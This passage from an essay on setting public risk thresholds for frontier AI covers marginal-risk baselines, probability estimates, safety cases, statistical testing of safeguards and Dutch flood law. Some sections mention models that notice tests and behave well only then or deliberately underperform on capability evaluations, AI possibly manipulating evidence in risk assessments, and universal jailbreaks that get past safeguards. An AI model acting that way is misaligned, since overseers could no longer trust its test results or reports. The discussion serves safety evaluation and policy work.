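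If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can rise a long way without any release exceeding the limit. Suppose there are 10 hospital shutdowns a year, each new model adds one more, and the limit is 1.5 additional shutdowns a year per release. Every release passes, but after six releases there are 16 shutdowns a year. With the baseline fixed at 10, the second release would fail because the increase would be two.

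Marginal risk can also understate the harm that competing models cause together. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and criminals are happy to use either. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Yet withdrawing both models would prevent several shutdowns a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that comparing new models with existing ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

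According to Stelling and colleagues, both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's older one let the company consider competitors' practices when judging its own safeguards. Anthropic now goes further and says that it cannot on its own follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument about what one company should do, but it does not show that the total risk is acceptable, and no single company is in a position to decide that for everyone.

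Anthropic's policy contains some protection against drift. The company promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own contribution is small. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report. The policy also defines one threshold against a fixed baseline. To judge whether a model could replace scarce experts on biological weapons, it suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline becomes harder to measure each year, as fewer people work without newer AI.

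### Turning evaluations into probabilities

Combining several pieces of evidence is difficult even without numbers. Anthropic's August report concludes that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this on four arguments, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

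Evidence that a model is safe can add up if the pieces are independent. If an analyst starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument for safety cuts those odds to a third, four independent arguments reduce them to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four arguments would fail together, perhaps because models behave well whenever they recognise a test, they count as one argument and the probability is 25%. Mobileye's calculation for two sensing systems also depended on the systems failing independently.

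Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want cyber thresholds to use explicit probabilities. They found that companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "meaningful" and divided models into safe and dangerous with a single line. Many did not specify whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. Some companies did include figures. Magic, a start-up, set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

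They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities by probabilities. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. Suppose that one node is the quality of a fraudulent email written by AI, and the next is whether an employee gives away a password. If 40% of the emails are of expert quality, and employees fall for 10% of those and 2% of the rest, the overall success rate is:

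40% × 10% + 60% × 2% = 5.2%

If new tests show that 70% of the emails are of expert quality, the rate rises to 7.6%, and the network updates later nodes, such as the number of hospitals that have to close. Analysts can therefore revise the estimate one piece at a time and see which assumptions affect it most.

Where data are scarce, experts supply the probabilities, and analysts decide how many real observations an expert's opinion should count for. Suppose the 10% estimate for expert-quality emails came from specialists, and a field trial then finds 18 successes in 100 attempts. If the analysts treat the specialists' opinion as equivalent to 20 earlier attempts, the new estimate is 20 out of 120, or 16.7%. If they treat it as equivalent to 200, the new estimate is 38 out of 300, or 12.7%. Only the first estimate would exceed a 15% limit, so the decision would depend on how much the analysts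 trust the specialists.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with email fraud but do not offer a definitive threshold. Their paper explains how to build an estimate. Showing that such estimates are accurate would require comparing many of them with later events.

Other researchers have asked experts for probabilities directly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Risk thresholds need estimates in this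 form, and these figures separate the effect of the models' ability from that of the safeguards.

Most specialists in the same survey expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests run with the researchers suggested that a model had already reached it by the spring of 2025. Experts who misjudge what AI can do today may also misjudge its consequences.

Groups of experts can also disagree widely. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Whether the estimated risk exceeded a threshold of 1% would therefore depend on which group was asked.

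### Scarce data, adaptive attackers and models that notice tests

Frontier AI has a short accident record, and even a long one would provide little evidence about the likelihood of very rare disasters. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small harms. This approach is promising in cybersecurity, where incidents are already accumulating. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, and a later espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The approach is less promising for engineered pandemics, because a small attack may provide little evidence about the chance of a large one.

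Attackers also adapt, unlike the forces on a bridge. Criminals look for gaps in a model's safeguards, and a workaround that one person publishes can help thousands of others. Developers respond by paying outsiders to find weaknesses and by monitoring use, so that they can revise the estimate when the safeguards fail, but this works only if they notice the failure. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Any estimate made during that time that assumed complete screening was too optimistic.

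Some models can tell when someone is testing them. A model might behave well only during tests, or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, even if no engineer designed it to. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Evaluators can compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, make tests more realistic, or study the model's internal workings. Each method provides some independent evidence, but none can yet replace the tests.

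AI's growing role in research makes this harder. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, in which case assessors must consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it does not independently verify the assessment.

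A more familiar problem is that developers have an interest in low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and dividing each risk into steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance of obtaining the material and another the chance of releasing it, so that neither could easily skew the overall estimate. Outside review can also expose weak reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR saw some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. This did not mean the risk was high, but someone who saw only Anthropic's rating would not have known how weak the argument was.

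Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report leaves out so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. In other cases, the company is working towards regular reviews, or its trust can request one.

Commercial incentives do not always favour release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The pause is better evidence of caution than any rating, but it is still the company's own decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's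 chief executive announced the pause, also calls for legislation to require risk assessment and auditing.

### A public taxonomy of evaluators' choices

A public authority could not review every decision that evaluators make about every model, but it could publish a taxonomy of recurring choices and separate what evidence can settle from what depends on caution. The table gives six examples.

| Choice | What evidence can establish | What someone still has to decide |
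|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | How success rises with more attempts | How persistent an attacker to plan for |
| Elicitation effort | Whether scores are still improving | When the search has gone on long enough |
| Pass mark | How test scores relate to real attacks | Whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and by how much |
| Baseline | What people can do with older tools | Which tools count as already available |
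| Strength of safeguards | How often they stop known attacks | How much to allow for unknown ones |
| Use of expert estimates | How widely experts disagree and how accurate they have been | Whether to use the middle of the range or the cautious end |

The authority could then set a default for each item in the last column. In the hospital example, it might specify ten attempts per task. The developer could still report the 15% score from single attempts and argue that it is more realistic, but the 45% score from ten attempts would count unless the authority agreed. Developers would also have to show how much each departure from a default changed the result, as the National Research Council's 2009 committee recommended for chemicals.

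Developers might train their models to do well on a fixed test, as car makers tuned engines for a fixed driving cycle. The authority could reduce this risk by publishing the defaults while keeping the tasks secret and changing them often. A taxonomy might also go out of date, since new models can saturate a test within months. But evaluators had to choose a baseline and a number of attempts for both old and new tests, so the list of choices should change more slowly than the tests.

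The work would also be expensive, particularly for small companies. A compute threshold could exempt models that are unlikely to be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues think compute thresholds are good for this kind of filtering.

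## How could an AI safety case take the risk threshold as an input?

Published defaults would settle many of an evaluator's choices, but someone would still have to combine the results into a judgement about the whole model. A safety case does this in a written argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim could leave blanks for a public authority to fill in, so that the authority decides what "safe enough" means. The developer would remain responsible for the argument and the evidence.

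### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed specific design rules, which gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules did not cover. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers now also write safety cases for healthcare and high-rise buildings, and keep them up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

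*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case. The objective is the top-level claim, for example that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and the evidence supports the smaller claims. The scope states the conditions and assumptions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

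Researchers at GovAI and what is now the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this structure to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template's top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists the easiest ways the model could enable familiar kinds of attack, such as helping a technical non-expert find weaknesses in national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer then tests the model on practice tasks chosen to stand in for this ability. A score no higher than the apprentices' supports the claim. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer commits to monitoring for them after release and revising the case if they appear.

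The steps depend on assumptions, for example that the practice tasks resemble real break-ins. Goemans and colleagues want developers to list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not follow from its evidence. If a reviewer shows that the tasks leave out a skill the model excels at, the argument fails even if every score is correct.

A tidy structure can also make a weak argument look strong. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

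### A claim with blanks

Suppose that a public authority has completed the top claim for a new model. The italics mark its choices:

> All AI releases together are allowed to raise the chance of *a misuse attack that kills at least 1,000 people* in *any one year* by no more than *1 in 10,000*, compared with *a world without those releases*. Releasing this model uses no more than *one twentieth* of that allowed increase. The tests of its safeguards support this claim with *95% confidence*.

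The authority could define the harm differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends measuring misuse risk by expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. A 5 in a million chance of 2,000 deaths therefore counts the same as a 1 in 100 chance of one death. An authority that especially fears large disasters might reject that equivalence, as the American nuclear advisers did when they proposed giving large accidents extra weight.

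The share matters because risks add up. If 20 releases each raised the chance of such an attack by 1 in 10,000, together they would raise it by about 1 in 500. A single model may also pose several kinds of risk, such as cyber and biological, which add up too. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to show that the total is acceptable. A developer is even less able to show this for the whole sector, since it does not know how dangerous its competitors' models are.

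Equal shares are simple, but a model with a million users would get the same share as one with a billion. They also require a forecast of the number of releases. If a twenty-first developer applied, the authority would have to shrink the other shares, refuse the newcomer or raise the limit, unless it had held some of the limit in reserve.

### From a public limit to 6,000 tests

One twentieth of 1 in 10,000 is 5 in a million a year. The developer's risk model assumes that people will make 10 serious attempts a year to use the model for such an attack. If the safeguards fail during an attempt, the model adds 0.001 to its chance of success. If they fail in a fraction q of attempts, the model therefore adds about 10 × q × 0.001 to the yearly chance of an attack. To stay within its share, the developer needs:

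q ≤ 0.000005/(10 × 0.001) = 1/2,000

The developer can now test its safeguards against this limit, but the limit is only as accurate as the risk model behind it. If there were actually 100 attempts a year, the safeguards would have to fail in no more than 1 attempt in 20,000 to meet the threshold.

Suppose that testers try n times to get past the safeguards and never succeed. This does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q and the trials are independent, each trial has a 1 − q chance of a clean result, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

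(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so:

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an upper bound of 1 in 2,000, the developer needs about 6,000 clean trials.

The 95% means that safeguards that fail once in 2,000 attempts would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the safeguards are good enough. Good safeguards may also not pass, because they would have to fail only about once in 57,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of passing. The developer can reduce this problem by running more trials. A plan with 9,500 trials that allows one failure gives the same 95% confidence, and safeguards that fail once in 18,000 attempts would pass it 90% of the time.

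The developer has to choose the test plan in advance. Suppose it plans 6,000 trials, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 9,500. Safeguards exactly at the limit would then have a nearly 8% chance of passing, because the extension gives them a second chance to pass. An authority could prevent this by requiring developers to register their test plans.

### What a stricter limit costs

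If the authority changes the limit or the confidence, the developer can keep the same argument and recalculate how much evidence it needs.

| Public limit per year | Highest failure rate of safeguards | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 | 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |
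| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | 600 million | 920 million |

A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. If a trial takes a skilled tester an hour, 6,000 trials would take one person about three years, which a large developer can easily afford. The 600 million trials in the last row would take 300,000 working years. Software can run trials much faster, but only with attacks that a person or another model has produced.

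Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective under which it is unacceptable for an event that kills at least 1,000 people to have an annual chance of 1 in 10 million or more. If an authority applied this limit to a single release, the risk model in the example would require about 300,000 clean trials. That might be feasible with automated testing, but probably not with people.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar division of labour for AI systems in general. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions that the system must handle. A statistical test then determines whether the system complies, without needing access to its internal workings. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide that limit among causes of failure such as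 glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs.

Levy and Perl's method slightly disturbs each test image many times, fits a bell curve to the system's confidence in the wrong answer, and extrapolates to estimate how often the system would make a mistake. It then averages these estimates over many images and bounds the error in that average with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use this formula to calculate the required number of images in advance. But to bound the error in the average to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2 billion billion images. The extrapolation also depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tails, as structural reliability calculations do. Their case study is a proof of concept and did not certify a real car.

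Such a strict limit may still be useful, but the developer has to show compliance mainly by calculation, for instance by multiplying the failure rates of several layers of safeguards. The result depends on whether those layers fail independently. An authority should know this before it sets the limit, because a looser limit that developers can check by testing may protect people better than a stricter one that they can check only by calculation.

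### Attackers who learn

Levy and Perl's method deliberately excludes malicious attacks and treats failures as random. The rule of three also needs trials that are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Attackers break both conditions because they search for weaknesses and share what they find.

Trials can be less independent than they look. Suppose the 6,000 trials consist of 60 techniques for getting past the safeguards, each tried on 100 dangerous requests. If a technique works either on every request or on none, the developer has run only 60 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/60, or 5%, which is a hundred times too high.

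The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any dangerous request. Suppose that there is a 1% chance each year that someone publishes one at the start of the year and that it works until the end. The 10 attempts in that year would all get past the safeguards, so this possibility alone adds:

1% × 10 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000

That limit applies to the entire sector. If the developer always fixed the problem within a month, the added chance would be about 8 in a million, still more than the model's share. If it took two weeks, the added chance would be about 4 in a million, leaving little room for any other kind of failure. Thousands of clean trials with older techniques would provide almost no evidence about this risk. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for several months, and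 that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for attackers' persistence by measuring how long it takes to get past safeguards, as well as whether attempts succeed. Skilled testers, with at least the resources of the amateurs they imitate, record how long they need to get each dangerous request answered. The developer adds this time to the time an attack would otherwise take. For example, someone willing to spend ten weeks might have a 4% chance of success without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards took six of those weeks, the remaining four might give only a 1% chance. The developer estimates the average chance of success with and without the model, and multiplies the difference by the number of attempts and the damage from a successful one.

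This calculation still assumes that attempts are independent and that their number stays fixed. Clymer and colleagues admit some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can choose cautious values to compensate. They also have the testers keep working after release, and require the developer to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough, but that would be too slow for an attack that someone could complete in a few days.

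Confidence in the tests also differs from confidence in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses expressing confidence in the argument as the probability that it adequately supports the top claim. In the example, safeguards that failed at every attempt would add about 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of an attack. Even a 1 in 2,000 chance that the tests had missed such a total failure would use up the model's share of the risk limit, and few reviewers could honestly claim to be that sure. With a 5% chance, the added risk would be five times the whole sector's limit. The authority therefore has to specify whether its 95% confidence requirement covers only the test results or also the assumptions that connect them to the real world.

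### Who sets the level in existing safety cases?

The published templates differ on who should choose the threshold. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account. Buhl and colleagues write that regulators typically set the objective where a safety case is legally required, but that developers can also choose it, in which case reviewers should assess that choice too. Clymer and colleagues use an explicit threshold, T, and suggest deriving it from the risk levels in a developer's own safety framework. An authority could replace T with its own number without changing the rest of the argument.

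Goemans and colleagues state their threshold in words because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The worked example has the same problem, since its 10 attempts and 0.001 are guesses. A public authority could fill the blank with a capability threshold instead of a probability. For example, it could require that a model not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and specify which tasks and which apprentices to use. It would then need a separate argument about how much risk that threshold allows.

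Companies currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability needs a safety case before its external release. The company judges whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". In doing so, it may consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards. The company acknowledges that these judgements are partly subjective. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it also called its estimates of expected harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain", and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

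Anthropic makes similar arguments in its risk reports. With its pilot report in 2025, it described a commitment to write an "affirmative case" for more capable models, explaining how it had brought the risks from misaligned goals down to acceptable levels. It published an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report. In 2026 it gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report.

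None of these reviewers decides how much risk is acceptable. AISI has planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than today's, with a focus on loss of control. These sketches could leave blanks for the risk thresholds from the beginning. However, a limit on loss of control would be harder to test than a limit on misuse, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

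### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification. It produces either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, and other people can check the result.

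Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a town. The specification requires the yearly chance of a flood to be no more than 1 in 1,000. The world model covers rainfall, the river and the speed of the gates. The verifier calculates that, under this world model, the chance of a flood is at most 1 in 3,000, so the system passes. If the town later wants a limit of 1 in 10,000, engineers have to improve the system or find a tighter bound, but they can keep the same world model. RSS, a model of safe driving, has a similar form. It uses physics as the world model and has parameters that a regulator could set.

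Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", and that collective deliberation should ideally determine these criteria. This assigns the threshold to the public more explicitly than most company frameworks do. The public's choice for a dam is mainly a number, but for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, somebody has to define harm. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An expert who translates "harm" into formal logic will therefore make many choices that belong to the public, in a form that most of the public cannot read.

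The main objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to build an accurate enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. For people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict, the model can allow a range of possible actions, and the system then has to be safe under all of them.

If a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A dam controller that acts every hour takes 8,760 steps a year. Even if ε is only one in a million, the chance that the guarantee fails during the year could be as high as 0.9%, about nine times the town's original limit. Allowing for every possible human action creates a different problem, because a useful system may not be safe under all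 of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs to predict only one that works. People also may not be able to inspect a world model that works inside a neural network. Their stronger reply is that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true, but it lets reviewers argue about it, as they can with the defeaters in an ordinary safety case.

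The approach is therefore most promising for narrow systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, cites seL4, a small, formally verified operating system kernel. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter that carries people. Engineers can describe what such software should do much more completely than what a general-purpose chatbot should do.

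### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

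The programme has since cancelled an £18 million plan to fund specialised machine-learning research and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), a leader of the programme said the competition would probably have selected no team, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

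If AI systems write the software and a small, trusted program checks the proofs, people can spend less time on the proofs. Ammann expects that trust will then depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people would still have to understand and audit.

The programme is also studying how to choose specifications collectively. ARIA has funded six teams from fields including economics, law, the social sciences and philosophy to work on how the technology and society connect. Ammann wants ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks. She also wants mathematical bargaining methods that can combine their preferences when these conflict or are only partly known. The goal is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". ARIA can fund and test such methods, but a specification would bind developers only if a body with legal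 authority adopted it.

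## How can a public body choose a risk threshold?

ARIA's research on collective choice is new, but public bodies have long had to choose a tolerable level of risk. They have inferred it from the risks people already run, asked people directly, weighed the cost of safety against the harm it prevents, borrowed another industry's threshold, or brought the affected groups together to deliberate. Dutch flood law combines several of these methods, and it is fairly clear what each one contributes.

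### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer society's tolerance for risk from accident statistics. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he reasoned that societies had reached acceptable balances between benefits and deaths by trial, error and correction, so those balances should show what people would accept from a new technology. He suggested that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones, and that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times as much risk from a technology that is twice as useful.

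*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and got different results. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then justify 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The curve for involuntary risks had only three usable points, so moving any of them changed it a great deal. One point was electricity, whose benefit Starr valued at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave $100.

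Starr had also found that miners' accident rates rose with about the cube of their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as the pay miners would earn even in a perfectly safe mine, and found that the extra risk was then roughly proportional to the extra pay.

The main weakness of this method, which better data would not remove, is that people's decisions depend on the information and choices they have. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other. Zeckhauser and Viscusi's *Risk Within Reason* (1990) argues that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. If so, accident statistics reflect society's mistakes as well as its preferences.

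### Asking people

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccination, skiing and nuclear power. Participants rated either the risks or the benefits, then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. In half of their judgements, they said the activity should be safer. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with.

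Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. This time, participants said an activity should be safer in only 26% of their judgements. In 1978, people had accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but this pattern had disappeared. Participants ranked handguns as the most dangerous item on the list but wanted them hardly any safer, while on average they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer.

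The studies do not show that Americans had become more tolerant of risk, because the two groups of participants differed and many of the risks had fallen between the studies. But no regulator could use these answers to set a limit for handguns or skiing. The surveys are more reliable about which kinds of risk worry people. In both studies, the main factors were uncertainty about the danger and dread, which people feel most about deadly disasters they cannot control. This could help an authority decide which harms need stricter limits, but not how strict those limits should be.

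### Weighing costs against harm

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke through Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956) answered in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* by finding the height that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods.

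In the simplest version of his model, each metre of extra height costs I, and a flood causes damage W. The yearly probability of a flood falls exponentially as the dike rises. If it starts at p₀, raising the dike by X metres reduces it to p = p₀·e^(−αX), where α is the rate of decline. The expected damage is then p·W a year. At a discount rate of δ, which makes later losses count for less, all the future damage together is worth p·W/δ today. Apart from fixed costs, the total is:

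I·X + p₀·e^(−αX)·W/δ

The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to X is zero, which means that I = α·p·W/δ. The optimal yearly probability of a flood is therefore:

p* = I·δ/(α·W)

Suppose that each metre costs €40 million, the discount rate is 2%, α is 2.5 per metre and a flood would cause €20 billion of damage. Then:

p* = (40 million × 0.02)/(2.5 × 20 billion) = 1/62,500

At this height, one more centimetre would cost €400,000. It would reduce the probability of a flood by about 2.5% and so prevent an average of €8,000 of damage a year. At a discount rate of 2%, preventing that damage every year is also worth €400,000 today, so there is nothing to gain by building higher or lower.

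The formula produces a threshold, but some of its inputs are political. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Optimal yearly probability | What would settle the input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 62,500 | |
| Each metre costs €60 million | 1 in 42,000 | Engineers' estimates |
| α is 3 | 1 in 75,000 | Records of storms and tides |
| The discount rate is 4% | 1 in 31,000 | Partly market rates, partly a view of what the present owes the future |
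| Damage counts double, to allow for deaths | 1 in 125,000 | A public decision about the value of safety |

Van Dantzig divided the inputs in a similar way. He expected research to improve the figures for storms and sinking land, and economists to estimate the value of buildings and farms. But he doubted that any market interest rate suited a decision about the next few centuries. To allow for deaths and the shock of a disaster, he multiplied the material damage by a factor, and wrote that choosing this factor required "a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists".

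He tried a factor of two. That values each life at roughly a million guilders on the 1953 figures, more than he thought anyone would accept as a general rule. Yet it would raise the dikes by less than 30 centimetres, because a small increase in height greatly reduces the probability of a flood. Smaller values per life would add only a centimetre or so, which he considered technically pointless and emotionally unacceptable.

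Van Dantzig also admitted that choosing values for the poorly known inputs was part of the political decision. With every input at its most pessimistic reasonable value, the dikes had to be 6.73 metres high. He considered this too pessimistic and suggested about 6 metres. At the rate he used for how flood probability falls with dike height, a flood is almost seven times as likely with 6-metre dikes as with 6.73-metre ones.

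Economists later found a mistake in the method itself. Van Dantzig's solution returns the flood probability to the same level each time engineers raise the dikes. Eijgenraam, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, showed that in a growing economy the expected yearly loss matters instead. In the example, the expected loss is €320,000 a year. If the property behind the dike doubles in value and the probability stays at 1 in 62,500, the expected loss doubles too, so the dike should become safer as the country gets richer. Eijgenraam and Morks (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, told the Dutch public that the legal flood standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect method, which was by then 50 years old.

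### A minimum for everyone

Even a correct cost-benefit calculation can produce a threshold that is unfair to some people. Suppose a small, deep polder (low-lying land surrounded by dikes) contains only €200 million of property, and the other figures are the same as before. The optimal probability of a flood is then 1 in 625 a year. If nobody could leave in time and a flood killed a tenth of the residents, each resident would have a 1 in 6,250 chance of drowning every year, mainly because the polder has few or poor residents, and so little property to protect.

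Dutch law now rules this out. The standards that took effect in 2017 aim to give everyone behind the main dikes a yearly risk of death by flooding of no more than 1 in 100,000. The Delta Programme, the government's flood-protection plan, promises to reach this level by 2050 at the latest. ENW, a Dutch network of flood experts, explains how engineers turn the limit into a requirement for each stretch of dike:

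individual risk = probability of flood × share of people killed × share not evacuated

Where a flood would kill 1% of the people present and 35% of residents would leave in time, the dike may fail at most once in about 650 years. The limit for the small polder is once in 10,000 years, which is 16 times stricter than the cost-benefit result.

The law generally sets each standard at the stricter of the individual limit and the cost-benefit result. The individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the 234 stretches of dike. The cost-benefit analysis values each death at €6.7 million and uses a discount rate of 5.5%. Officials also checked the chance of a flood killing very many people at once, and set stricter standards for six stretches in the southwest for that reason. ENW describes the standards as the result of a political process. Parliament wrote them into law, so a new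 discount rate does not change them automatically, but the government must review them every twelve years.

Cost-benefit analysis alone would concentrate protection where property is most valuable, while a limit on individual risk doesn't account for the total losses a city could suffer. Using both requires more political choices than van Dantzig's formula did, but each choice is simple enough for a legislator to understand and vote on.

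### Borrowing a number

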